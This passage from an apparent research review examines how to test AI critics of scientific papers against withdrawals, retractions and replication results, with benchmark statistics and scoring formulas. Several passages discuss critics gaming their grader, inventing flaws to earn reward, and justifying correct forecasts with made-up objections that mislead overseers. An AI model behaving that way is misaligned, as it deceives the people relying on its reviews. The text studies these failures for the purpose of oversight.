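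Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts doesn't ensure that the flaws it reports are real. Shao and colleagues first trained their proof checker to match scores from experts, who gave each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the checker's score and the experts'. If the experts gave a proof 0, the checker earned full reward for also giving it 0, even if it cited a gap that didn't exist. They then trained a second model to rate whether the reported problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by that rating. The average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. But the second model's ratings were used both to train the checker and to measure its improvement, so some of the gain may come from the checker learning to write analyses that the second model rates highly.

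Several systems trained to write full reviews have weaker safeguards against false criticism. In *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026), part of the reward is the sum of scores for nine aspects of a review, including criticism. A classifier estimates how much the review addresses each aspect, but not whether its criticisms are true. Another part of the reward, for agreeing with an AI-written assessment of the paper's novelty, seems to have made the reviews less critical during training. The reward in *ProReviewer* (2026) includes a completeness score that requires at least one weakness, so a review of a flawless paper would have to find fault to earn full marks. The penalties described in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), for endless literature searches and for reviews that are too long or too short, limit padding but not false objections.

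### Small error detectors

Tu and colleagues also tested whether training could turn small, cheap models into good critics. They first trained the models on 5,161 examples, mostly single sections of papers with planted errors, along with the type, location and explanation of each error. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.6 × precision + 0.4 × conciseness, minus 0.8 for an empty answer and 0.5 for the wrong format. Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card, improved from 40.5% to 56.6% in recall and from 38.5% to 63.1% in precision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without this training, had 82.0% recall but only 20.5% precision.

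The test sections contained 1.11 planted errors on average. Judging by recall and precision, the trained Qwen model reported about one error per section, and Claude more than four. Qwen's advantage in precision may therefore come partly from having learned how many errors to expect. When each model could report only one error, Qwen found 52.3% and Claude 45.8%, so the training also improved Qwen's choice of what to report.

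This success may not carry over to ordinary papers. The models that planted the test errors had also planted errors in the training data, and the AI judge that computed the rewards also graded the test. Most sections of a real paper contain no serious error, but the detector trained on sections with planted errors and lost points for empty answers, so it had little opportunity to learn when to report nothing.

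### Failures that developers admit

Authors who tried the Paper Assistant Tool most often reported that it had outdated knowledge (which included making false claims about dates), misread PDFs, and wrongly claimed that proofs were incorrect. Jayaram and colleagues say they have dealt with the first two problems by improving search and parsing, but are still working on the third.

Parsing errors are common because most AI critics first convert the PDF into text. In pilot tests for *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, the conversion garbled some equations, and the models reported the garbled symbols as errors in the papers. The researchers had GPT-4.1 correct the text against images of each page, then checked every page by hand. Biswas and colleagues gave their system both the PDF and the converted text, but it still misread some equations and tables. Users also complained that its reviews were too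 long and dwelt on minor issues.

The most common weakness that Kim and colleagues' study found in AI reviews was ignorance of a field's norms, which affected 54 comments. In one, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internal and are not expected to publish it. A judge from outside the field could confirm that the details were missing and still give the objection too much weight.

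## Checking objections against withdrawals, corrections and retractions

When authors withdraw a preprint because a proof fails, they sometimes say where. An experimenter can give the original version to an AI critic and see whether it finds the same flaw. Authors know their work well and have little reason to disown a correct result, so their admission is strong evidence that something is wrong. Journal corrections and retractions can be used the same way, although publishers retract many papers for reasons other than a mistake in the text.

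### Withdrawn preprints

The main source of such cases is WithdrarXiv, which Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) built from arXiv, the largest preprint server for mathematics, physics and computer science. It covers more than 14,000 papers withdrawn up to September 2024 and includes the comments explaining why. The researchers sorted the comments into 100 clusters, read the clusters to define ten reasons for withdrawal, and had GPT-4 assign one of these reasons to each comment. GPT-4's choices agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,620 comments.

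In only about 40% of the comments (6,018), the authors report a critical error. In another 3,143 they call the work incomplete, and in 2,843 they say it was incorporated into another paper. A critic tested on every withdrawn paper would therefore search many in which nobody has reported an error.

WithdrarXiv-Check narrows the collection to errors that a critic could find. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the 6,018 comments and kept the 2,190 that clearly specified the error. The researchers then checked those by hand and kept 1,225, removing cases that Gemini had misjudged, duplicate versions of the same paper, and papers not in English. They also removed a group of papers whose authors all cited a crucial sign error in equation 1, apparently because arXiv had once offered that wording as a template.

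The manual check also excluded errors that nobody could be expected to find in the manuscript, such as a bug in the code, unreliable raw data, a mistake in a cited paper, or a conflict with later observations. This makes the test fairer to a critic that reads only the paper, but it removes much of what goes wrong in experimental science. About half of the remaining papers are in mathematics, more than a quarter are in physics, and only 4% are from outside mathematics, physics and computer science.

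The researchers tested five models on 245 of the papers and let each model report up to five problems per paper. The table shows how often both AI judges found that one of those problems matched the authors' reason for withdrawal.

| Model | Problems reported per PDF | Error found, from PDF | Error found, from LaTeX source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8 | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 39.2% | 36.3% |
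| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 38.4% | 34.7% |
| o4-mini | 4.7 | 38.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 11.0% | 24.1% |

With 245 papers, the margin of error on o3's score is about six percentage points either way, so the small differences between the two formats mean little for most models. The exception is Claude, which reported no problem in 64.9% of the PDFs. When it did report a problem, it found the authors' error about 31% of the time, which is much closer to the other models' rates.

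WithdrarXiv-Check has no control papers. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a small dataset with controls. It contains 26 mathematics papers whose authors withdrew them because the result was already known, and 52 papers from the same fields and roughly the same years that weren't withdrawn. That dataset is for testing novelty, and 14 of the 26 withdrawal comments don't identify the earlier work. Papers with errors could easily be matched with controls in the same way.

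Newer scores on WithdrarXiv-Check are lower. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (*Beyond Imitation*, 2026) tested four systems that write full conference-style reviews. Their own system, which reads the paper in three passes with Claude Sonnet 4, found the authors' error in 16.1% of papers, and the other three found it in 2.4% to 9.0%. The judge was o3, which also judged the earlier test, where the o3 critic scored 50.2%.

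The lower scores don't mean that critics got worse. The earlier models only had to list the most critical errors, while these systems also had to cover strengths, weaknesses, questions and a score. The systems were designed with machine-learning papers in mind, and none used a 2026 model. The two tests may also have used different sets of papers, since the reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers of papers out of 211, not 245. The low scores do suggest that a system can produce a complete-looking review without finding a paper's fatal error.

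Teo and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which a review only had to raise a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal comment. Their system's score rose to 26.1%. They introduced the rule after seeing cases like that of a paper whose authors had blamed "a flaw in Lemma 9" without giving details. The review had complained that the proof relied on Lemmas 7 and 9, whose correctness was not convincingly established, and had singled out the intricate algorithm in Lemma 9, but the judge did not accept this as an exact match.

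It is hard to say whether the judge was right. The system may have identified the flaw, or it may have flagged Lemma 9 only because it was the most complicated part of the proof. The withdrawal comment gives only the location of the error, so we can't use it to tell which happened. Labels like this remain after the filtering, and they are least useful for deciding whether the critic understood the problem.

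### Errors that authors acknowledged

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduces SPOT, a benchmark that adds errors from published papers. It draws on both WithdrarXiv and comments from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise papers after publication, often anonymously. GPT-4o first kept the comments that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table, leaving 1,855 from WithdrarXiv and 25,378 from PubPeer.

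The next filter removed errors that a reader could confirm only with outside material, such as an image that also appears in a different paper. The SPOT team also dropped papers from before 2024 to avoid those in GPT-4o's training data. This left 58 cases from WithdrarXiv and 215 from PubPeer. The team then discarded any PubPeer criticism that the paper's authors had not explicitly accepted, and two groups of annotators checked that each remaining error was visible in the archived PDF.

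The final SPOT benchmark has 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 led to a published correction (erratum) and 32 to a retraction. SPOT counts a withdrawn preprint as a retraction. Of the errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures, 18 are inconsistencies in data, and nine are of other kinds. The team removed many duplicated figures, which would otherwise have dominated the benchmark, so the mix does not show how common each kind of error is.

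The errors also differ greatly in importance. In a chemistry paper on porous materials, the authors mislabelled several samples, but this did not affect the conclusions. In a preprint on algebraic geometry, the authors unintentionally introduced an extra assumption near the start. They withdrew the preprint, although one of its main theorems still holds if that assumption is stated. Finding either error counts as much towards recall as finding a gap that invalidates a whole proof.

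A third case shows how little readers can learn from a correction about the rest of a paper. A 2024 article in the *Journal of Sustainable Development* argued that human carbon dioxide emissions are negligible compared with natural ones. SPOT labels the error as a miscalculation in one section, where the author misapplied a standard formula. If a critic attacked the central argument but overlooked the miscalculation, SPOT would count one false alarm and one miss.

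The best models of early 2025 did badly. The table gives average scores over eight runs. The last column is the share of errors found in at least one of four runs.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Found within four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.1% | 21.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended reasoning) | 3.0% | 6.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 17.8% |
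| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

At a precision of 6.1%, someone using o3 would read about 16 objections for each one that matched a label, though some of the other 15 may have been valid.

Recall varies widely between kinds of error. Within four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found less than 5% of the equation and proof errors but 44.4% of the duplicated figures. A single recall figure therefore depends heavily on how many errors of each kind the benchmark contains.

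The length of the papers was part of the difficulty. In another experiment, the SPOT team gave models only the page containing the error. They used 36 errors, excluding those in equations and proofs, which often depend on earlier pages. Recall rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 8.5 for o3, so these models could recognise some errors that they missed when reading the whole paper. This is a reason to test critics on complete papers when studying oversight, since nobody will know in advance which page contains the error.

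### From 21% to 90%

In June 2026, Jayaram and colleagues tested newer critics on a subset of SPOT containing 29 equation and proof errors from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and Google's Paper Assistant Tool found 89.7%.

Part of the improvement over o3's 21.1% comes from the choice of errors, since o3's figure covers all 91. On equation and proof errors, o3 had already reached 62.6% within four runs, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from one call.

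Comparing o3's score over four runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from one is also unfair. SPOT does not report o3's single-run score on equation and proof errors, but the other results allow a rough estimate. These errors made up about two thirds of all the errors o3 found within four runs. If the share was the same in a single run, o3 found about 30% of the equation and proof errors per run. The score would then have risen from about 30% with o3 to 55% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, before allowing for the grader.

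The later test used a more lenient grader, which probably explains part of that gap. It is unclear how much, because Jayaram and colleagues did not regrade o3's output under their own rule.

The comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Paper Assistant Tool is cleaner, because the papers, the grader and the underlying model were the same. A single call to Gemini found 16 of the 29 errors, and the tool found 26. With so few errors, the plausible detection rate is roughly 38% to 72% for the single call and 74% to 96% for the tool, so the tool very likely does find more. However, it can search the web, and Jayaram and colleagues don't mention blocking its access to the public withdrawal notices. A newer model may also have learned of a withdrawal in training.

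Jayaram and colleagues conclude that a single AI call on each arXiv submission would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers. That may be true, but they did not report how many false objections came with the correct ones. arXiv had received about 2.6 million papers by November 2024, and WithdrarXiv contains 6,018 withdrawals for critical errors, or about one for every 430 papers. Almost all of the objections from such a system would therefore concern papers that nobody has withdrawn, and the SPOT results don't show how many of those objections would be right.

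### Journal retractions

Journal retractions far outnumber the cases in SPOT. The usual source is the database of Retraction Watch, an organisation that reports on retractions. Crossref, a non-profit that registers identifiers for scholarly papers, acquired the database in 2023 and made it free to use. According to TUHH Library (2026), the database now has more than 63,000 retracted articles, and publishers retracted over 10,000 in 2023. Each retraction has one or more of 111 reason codes, so an experimenter could in principle select papers retracted for errors.

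The codes are less helpful than they look. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) grouped similar codes across 46,087 of the retractions. The most common reason was a problem with the results or conclusions (39.2%), followed by the involvement of a third party (36.0%), plagiarism (30.8%), concerns about data (25.5%) and concerns about peer review (22.7%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because a retraction can have several reasons.

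More than half of the retractions coded for problems with results or conclusions, which sound like errors a critic should find, came from one publisher, Hindawi. It retracted thousands of papers in 2022 and 2023 after discovering large-scale manipulation. Most of Hindawi's retractions also have codes for third parties and concerns about peer review, which is consistent with mass retractions of work from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. Without Hindawi, the share of retractions with a results or conclusions code falls from 39% to about 22%.

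Honest error makes up an even smaller share in other classifications. RetractBASE's *2025 insights* describes an open database of more than 130,000 records, including both retracted papers and the notices about them. Fake peer review accounts for 16.6% of the records, manipulation of data or images for 10.9%, plagiarism for 6.8%, and methodological flaws for 1.9%.

Fraud can leave traces in a manuscript, such as impossible statistics or a duplicated image. But a paper with invented data can be internally consistent, and a paper whose authors reviewed their own submission under a false name may contain no mistakes. If a critic finds nothing wrong with such a paper, the retraction doesn't show that the critic missed anything.

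Many retraction notices give too little information to check an objection against. Of the 10,094 retractions by IEEE, a large engineering publisher, 9,526 are coded as having a notice with limited or no information. At ACM, a computing society, 348 of 354 retractions cite compromised peer review, and nearly all of these came from two conference proceedings that ACM retracted together in 2021. A benchmark that sampled retractions at random would contain many papers from a few such batches.

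The database is also a poor source of corrections, which make up only 790 of its 49,268 entries for these ten publishers. Another 98 entries are reinstatements, in which a publisher reversed an earlier retraction, so even a retraction is occasionally wrong.

### Predicting retraction instead of finding the error

Some researchers use retraction as a label for the whole paper, so a model only has to predict whether the paper was retracted. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) introduced such a benchmark, with more than 12,000 biomedical articles. The benchmark gives the model each article's title, abstract, authors, affiliations and journal, but not the full text.

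Predicting retractions is much less useful for testing oversight than for helping a publisher decide which papers to investigate, because a model can predict them well without finding anything wrong with a paper. The name of the journal alone is informative, since Hindawi's retraction rate since 1997 is 320 per 10,000 papers, compared with about 4 per 10,000 for Elsevier. Affiliations are also informative. In Oppenlaender's data, papers with authors at Chinese institutions make up about 65% of retractions but only 16.5% of publications. A model that had learned these patterns would flag sound papers from journals with many retractions and miss flawed ones from respected laboratories.

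Databases also differ in which papers they list as retracted. *Dataset for Reassessment of the agreement in retraction indexing* compares four of them. In April 2023, 49,924 items appeared as retracted in at least one of the four, and the databases were inconsistent for more than a fifth of these items. An experimenter who relies on one database could easily include a retracted paper among the supposedly sound ones.

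### Wrong papers that stand

Most flawed papers never reach any of these datasets. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a blog post from the University of Regensburg, puts retractions at 0.02% to 0.04% of all articles and the current yearly rate at around 0.2%. It also cites estimates that 40% to more than 80% of the remaining literature is unreliable. Those estimates are contestable, and "unreliable" covers much more than "wrong". Even so, Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in at least 24% of accepted AI papers, over a hundred times the yearly retraction rate.

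The absence of a retraction is almost no evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose that 30% of papers contain a serious error and that publishers retract 0.2% of all papers, all for such errors. Of the remaining papers, 29.9% contain a serious error. A test that treated unretracted papers as sound would mark a critic wrong for correctly identifying these errors.

Waiting longer helps only a little. The median time from publication to retraction ranges from 41 days at IEEE to 4.3 years at PLoS, and some errors last much longer. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) reported that AI agents were finding faults in decades-old papers.

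Errors are the most common reason for withdrawing a preprint, while misconduct is a much more common reason for journal retractions than for withdrawals. In the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Vedran Katavić, who studies retractions at the University of Zagreb, attributes the difference to peer review, which he says generally removes factual and methodological errors before publication. That can be only part of the explanation, since reviewers for the *BMJ* found fewer than a third of the major errors planted in their test articles. Another likely reason is that an author can withdraw a preprint with a one-line comment, whereas a journal retraction often follows a long investigation and damages the author's reputation.

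Requiring the authors to admit the error makes the labels more trustworthy but also selects for clear-cut mistakes. An author can hardly deny a wrong sign or a duplicated image, but can argue for years about whether the control group was badly chosen or the data support a weaker conclusion. The SPOT team deliberately left out such disputes, and only about 30% of the 273 cases checked for an admission made it into the benchmark. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* and WithdrarXiv-Check are also least able to score disputed judgements about what results imply, which is where a judge who isn't an expert would most need a critic's help.

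## Checking objections against replication results

A replication tests a published claim again with new data. Researchers can replicate a claim that nobody suspects, and they don't need its authors to admit a mistake. A replication project therefore provides labels for both claims that hold up and claims that fail, whereas collections of retracted papers contain only failures.

The largest recent project is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In SCORE, 865 researchers assessed claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018 (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Some forecast which claims would replicate, some built software to do the same, and others ran the replications.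 SCORE also covered reproduction (repeating an analysis on the original data). In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues had language models do this for 180 studies.

### What SCORE found

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. All the claims were positive results, such as a difference between two groups. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and had other researchers review their plans in advance. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one.

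A replication usually counts as successful if its result is statistically significant and shows the same pattern as the original. By that test, 151 of the 274 claims replicated (55.1%). Another 24 produced a significant result in the opposite direction, and 98 showed no significant effect. Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts equally, the success rate is 49.3%.

The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because SCORE chose only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to get a significant result.

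The 164 papers are not a random sample of the literature. Teams started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers, and which ones they started depended on cost, feasibility and who was available. Expensive studies may replicate more or less often than cheap ones.

### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues compared thirteen definitions of a successful replication and found that the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest definition requires the original effect to lie within the replication's 95% confidence interval. The most lenient requires the combined effect from the original and the replication to differ from zero, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. A small part of the range may come from differences in which papers were included, since some definitions applied to only about two thirds of them.

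Whether a study counts as replicated can depend on the definition used. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.25 in 206 people, and a replication finds 0.10 in 545 people. These are the median effects and sample sizes in SCORE.

| Definition of success | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The replication is significant in the same direction | p is about 0.02 | Success |
| The original effect is within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 0.25 is outside 0.02 to 0.18 | Failure |
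| The replication's effect is within the range predicted from the original, allowing for chance in both studies | 0.10 is just inside 0.09 to 0.39 | Success |
| The pooled effect differs from zero | The pooled effect is 0.14, with p below 0.001 | Success |

Suppose an AI critic had objected that the original study was too small and probably exaggerated the effect. The effect fell by more than half in the replication, so the critic seems to have been right. But an experimenter who used the significance test would record a successful replication and count the objection as a false alarm. Experimenters should therefore choose a definition of successful replication that suits the objection before they see the results.

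The label is also noisy under any single definition. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) calculates how well several definitions perform with sample sizes like SCORE's. It finds that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm verdict. Of the 274 claims, 259 had only one replication.

A replication can fail because the true effect is small. The 99.6% figure is the chance of detecting an effect of the published size, and published effects tend to be too large. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 people has only about a 65% chance of a significant result, so about a third of such replications would fail even though the effect is real. Van Aert and colleagues found that the significance test worked well for effects this small when the replication had 2,231 participants.

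Tyner and colleagues warn that a failed replication doesn't prove a claim wrong. The replication may differ from the original in some way that matters. For example, a 2009 study showed Americans material about President Obama. A team repeating it has to decide whether to use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. A successful replication doesn't prove a claim right either, because both studies may share a design flaw that produces the same misleading result.

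### How well people forecast replications

Two SCORE teams collected human forecasts, which give a baseline for AI. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, in which people traded contracts tied to the replication outcomes. If a contract pays one dollar when a claim replicates and nothing otherwise, a price of 70 cents suggests that traders put the chance of replication at about 70%. The other team, repliCATS, used small groups. Each member privately estimated the chance that a claim would replicate, discussed the claim with the others and then privately estimated again. The organisers combined the estimates with a formula.

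*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. Median accuracy, the share of claims classified correctly, was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS.

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that didn't, with ties counting as half. If 20 of the 37 claims had replicated and 17 had failed, there would be 340 pairs of one success and one failure. An AUC of 0.76 would mean the forecasts put about 258 of those pairs in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

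Thirty-seven replications are too few for a precise estimate of accuracy. The 95% margin of error on 73% is about

1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 37) = 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%. The markets classified 27 claims correctly and the groups 25, so the difference between the two methods comes down to two claims. A margin of five points would take about 300 replications, more than SCORE carried out.

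Smaller tests have had mixed results. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, found 84% accuracy on 25 claims with the repliCATS method, but the outcomes of those replications were already public. The researchers left out ten claims that had received media attention and asked participants to stay out of the discussion if they knew the answer.

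*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers well-known psychology experiments. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, but the confidence interval was 0.07 to 0.69. The traders were also too optimistic, predicting that 70% of the experiments would replicate when 57% did.

Experience doesn't seem to help much in predicting whether claims will replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* compared the results of 29 new replications with forecasts by experienced and beginner groups. Experienced groups classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginner groups 69%, and the two didn't differ significantly in accuracy.

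### The Brier score

AUC ignores whether the probabilities themselves are right, so forecasting contests often use the Brier score. For N claims, it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores exactly 0.25, because the gap is always 0.5. A forecaster who picks numbers between 0 and 1 at random scores about 0.33.

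The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the share of claims that replicate. It is highest when half of them do, and the forecaster can't change it. Calibration error measures how far the forecasts are from the actual replication rates. If 60% of the claims given a 70% chance replicate, the forecaster is overconfident about them. Resolution measures how much the actual rate differs between claims with high forecasts and claims with low ones.

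Suppose a forecaster gives 50 claims a 70% chance of replicating and another 50 a 30% chance, and that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second replicate. Uncertainty is 0.25, calibration error is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, and resolution is (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01. The Brier score is therefore 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for every claim. The forecasts do contain information, with an AUC of 0.60, but overconfidence cancels the benefit. With forecasts of 60% and 40%, the score would have improved to 0.24.

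### Machine forecasts

Three teams built systems for SCORE to forecast whether claims would replicate, using different methods, including a market in which software agents traded with one another. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

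The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications, then invited outside teams to predict replication results. The contest, described in the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), gave teams hundreds of earlier replication results for training. For each new claim, teams received the text of the result, details of the article and, when available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method and submit up to three sets of forecasts, and only the best set counted.

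The first two rounds used SCORE claims whose replication results were not yet public. The third used claims about health behaviour from a different project.

| | Round 1 (2025) | Round 2 (2025–26) | Round 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams scoring better than 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Share of all claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points (78% against 33%) | 32 points (61% against 29%) |

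*Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 in round two, and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Human forecasters had a higher AUC of 0.76, but on different claims, and only 37 of them. The gap in replication rates between top-rated and bottom-rated claims was close to what people had achieved in an earlier experiment. In the Center for Open Science's *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments*, 83% of the studies with the highest market prices replicated, against 33% of those with the lowest.

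Round three is harder to interpret. The Center for Open Science attributes its weaker scores partly to lower resolution but probably more to poor calibration. Teams had seen replication rates of 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds and may have expected a similar rate, but only 46% of the new claims replicated.

With only 41 claims, a team could also score well by luck. A team that knew nothing and randomly gave each claim a 35% or 65% chance would have about a 17% chance of scoring better than 0.25, compared with about 5% on 130 claims. If it submitted three unrelated sets of guesses and counted the best, its chance on 41 claims would rise to about 43%. Real submissions from one team are probably much more alike, so the increase would be smaller. Even so, eight successes out of 15 in round three are much weaker evidence of skill than 15 out of 15 in round two.

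The organisers don't consider the problem solved. After round two, the Center for Open Science said that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 for automated prediction to be a viable way to evaluate research.

### Forecasting without criticising

The contest scored forecasts, not objections. A failed replication counts against a claim, but it doesn't show which objection to the claim was right. This is the main obstacle to testing critics on replication results.

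One claim in the contest was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. A critic of such a study might object that the sample was too small. The critic might also object that the exercise used to make people think about conflicting goals put them in a bad mood, which made them feel rushed.

If the replication fails, the small sample may be the reason, but the failure doesn't support the objection about mood. If a bad mood caused the original result, a replication with the same exercise should produce the same result, so the critic could be right about the mood even though the claim replicates. Similarly, SCORE's researchers found that whether a claim replicates is only weakly related to whether its original analysis can be reproduced or whether the claim holds up under other reasonable analyses. A valid objection to a paper's statistics may therefore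 be of little help in predicting whether its claim will replicate.

About 45% of SCORE's claims failed to replicate. If an experimenter marked every objection to a failed claim as correct, a critic that complained about the sample size of every study would be marked correct about 45% of the time.

Models can forecast replications, as they can retractions, without finding anything wrong with a paper. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) used software traders to forecast replications from 41 features of each paper, including its statistics, authors, journal and funding acknowledgements. People use such cues too. In Wintle and colleagues' study, the more accurate participants more often cited effect size or reputation, such as the reputation of the research field, in their reasons.

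Current language models can forecast results without seeing the paper. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of studies, most of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effect sizes. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021 squared standard deviations, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

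This ability is useful, but it complicates the test of a critic. A model could correctly predict from a published effect's implausible size that it won't replicate, then support the prediction with an invented flaw. The prediction would score well, but an overseer who relied on the explanation would be misled about the paper.

### Scoring the change in a forecast

One remedy is to measure how much an objection improves somebody else's forecast. A judge reads the paper and estimates the probability that the claim will replicate, then reads one objection and estimates it again. The objection's score is the improvement in the judge's Brier score:

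gain = (first forecast − outcome)² − (second forecast − outcome)²

Suppose the judge's forecast falls from 0.55 to 0.35 and the claim then fails to replicate. The Brier score improves by 0.18, from 0.55² = 0.3025 to 0.35² = 0.1225. If the claim had replicated, the score would have worsened by 0.22, from 0.45² = 0.2025 to 0.65² = 0.4225.

If claims like this one replicate with probability p, the average gain is

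0.18 × (1 − p) − 0.22 × p = 0.18 − 0.40p

This is positive only if p is below 0.45, the midpoint between the two forecasts. So an objection that merely sounds convincing will lose points on average if the judge's first forecast was about right.

The repliCATS groups already followed a similar procedure, in which members made a forecast, heard other people's reasons and then forecast again. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains both rounds of forecasts and the written reasoning for 4,000 claims. Researchers could use it to study which kinds of reasoning precede better forecasts. But participants saw and discussed many reasons at once, so researchers can't credit an improvement to one objection. Most of the claims also have no replication result.

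A single gain of 0.18 is weak evidence that an objection was good, because a bad objection to a claim that happens to fail gets the same score. Suppose that a critic's objections always lower the judge's forecast from 0.55 to 0.35, and that 35% of the claims replicate, so the second forecast is perfectly calibrated. The average gain is 0.04, but individual scores are either 0.18 or −0.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. An experimenter would need about 180 papers for an 80% chance of distinguishing that average gain from zero at the 5% significance level.

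Testing weaker objections takes far more papers. If each objection moves the forecast only from 0.55 to 0.45, and 45% of the claims replicate, the average gain is 0.01 and the experiment needs nearly 800 papers. That is almost five times as many as SCORE replicated, and SCORE's results are now public, so newer models may have been trained on them. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because it averages out differences between judges but each claim still has only one outcome.

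If judges forecast the size of the effect, the test might need fewer papers, because a replication correlation of 0.02 is more informative than the word "failed". Forecasting the size would also give credit to a critic who correctly says that an effect is real but exaggerated.

### Irrelevant and shuffled objections

Forecasts can also improve for reasons unrelated to an objection's content. The traders in Chandrashekar and colleagues' study expected 70% of the experiments to replicate, and 57% did. A judge who gave every claim a 70% chance when 57% replicated would have a Brier score of 0.262. If harsh but uninformative criticism made the judge lower every forecast to 57%, the score would improve to 0.245. That gain of 0.017 is larger than the 0.01 from the weaker but informative objections above, and it comes entirely from reducing the judge's overall optimism.

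To detect this, an experimenter can shuffle the objections between papers, so that some judges read one written about a different paper. If shuffled objections improve forecasts as much as real ones, the critic has contributed nothing specific to the paper. The two papers need to be similar, since a judge will dismiss a complaint about a reaction-time task if the study was a survey of voters.

As another control, some judges should read an irrelevant objection to the same paper, such as a true but harmless point about a badly labelled graph, written in the same tone and at the same length as the real objection. Others should make a second forecast without reading any objection, because people may change their minds just by thinking about the paper again. The experimenter should assign judges to these conditions at random.

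How much a judge's forecast changes doesn't measure an objection's quality. In the study of COVID-19 preprints, beginners changed their forecasts significantly more after discussion than experienced participants, but the two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate.

The critic may also give its own forecast instead of an argument, writing that a result "will probably not replicate", and the judge may defer to it. Or it may point out that the p-value is close to 0.05, which may help the judge by supplying a statistic that anyone could have looked up. Experimenters can reduce both effects by removing overall verdicts from the objections and by showing judges the sample size, effect size and p-value before their first forecast.

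Shuffling objections among papers won't catch a critic that correctly identifies weak papers and invents serious flaws only in those. Its objections would improve forecasts more when paired with the right papers than when shuffled, even though they were false. Requiring one objection of similar severity for every paper would make it harder for the critic to indicate which papers are weak. But someone still has to check the paper to find out whether the alleged flaw exists.

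## Checking objections against the judgement of experts and authors

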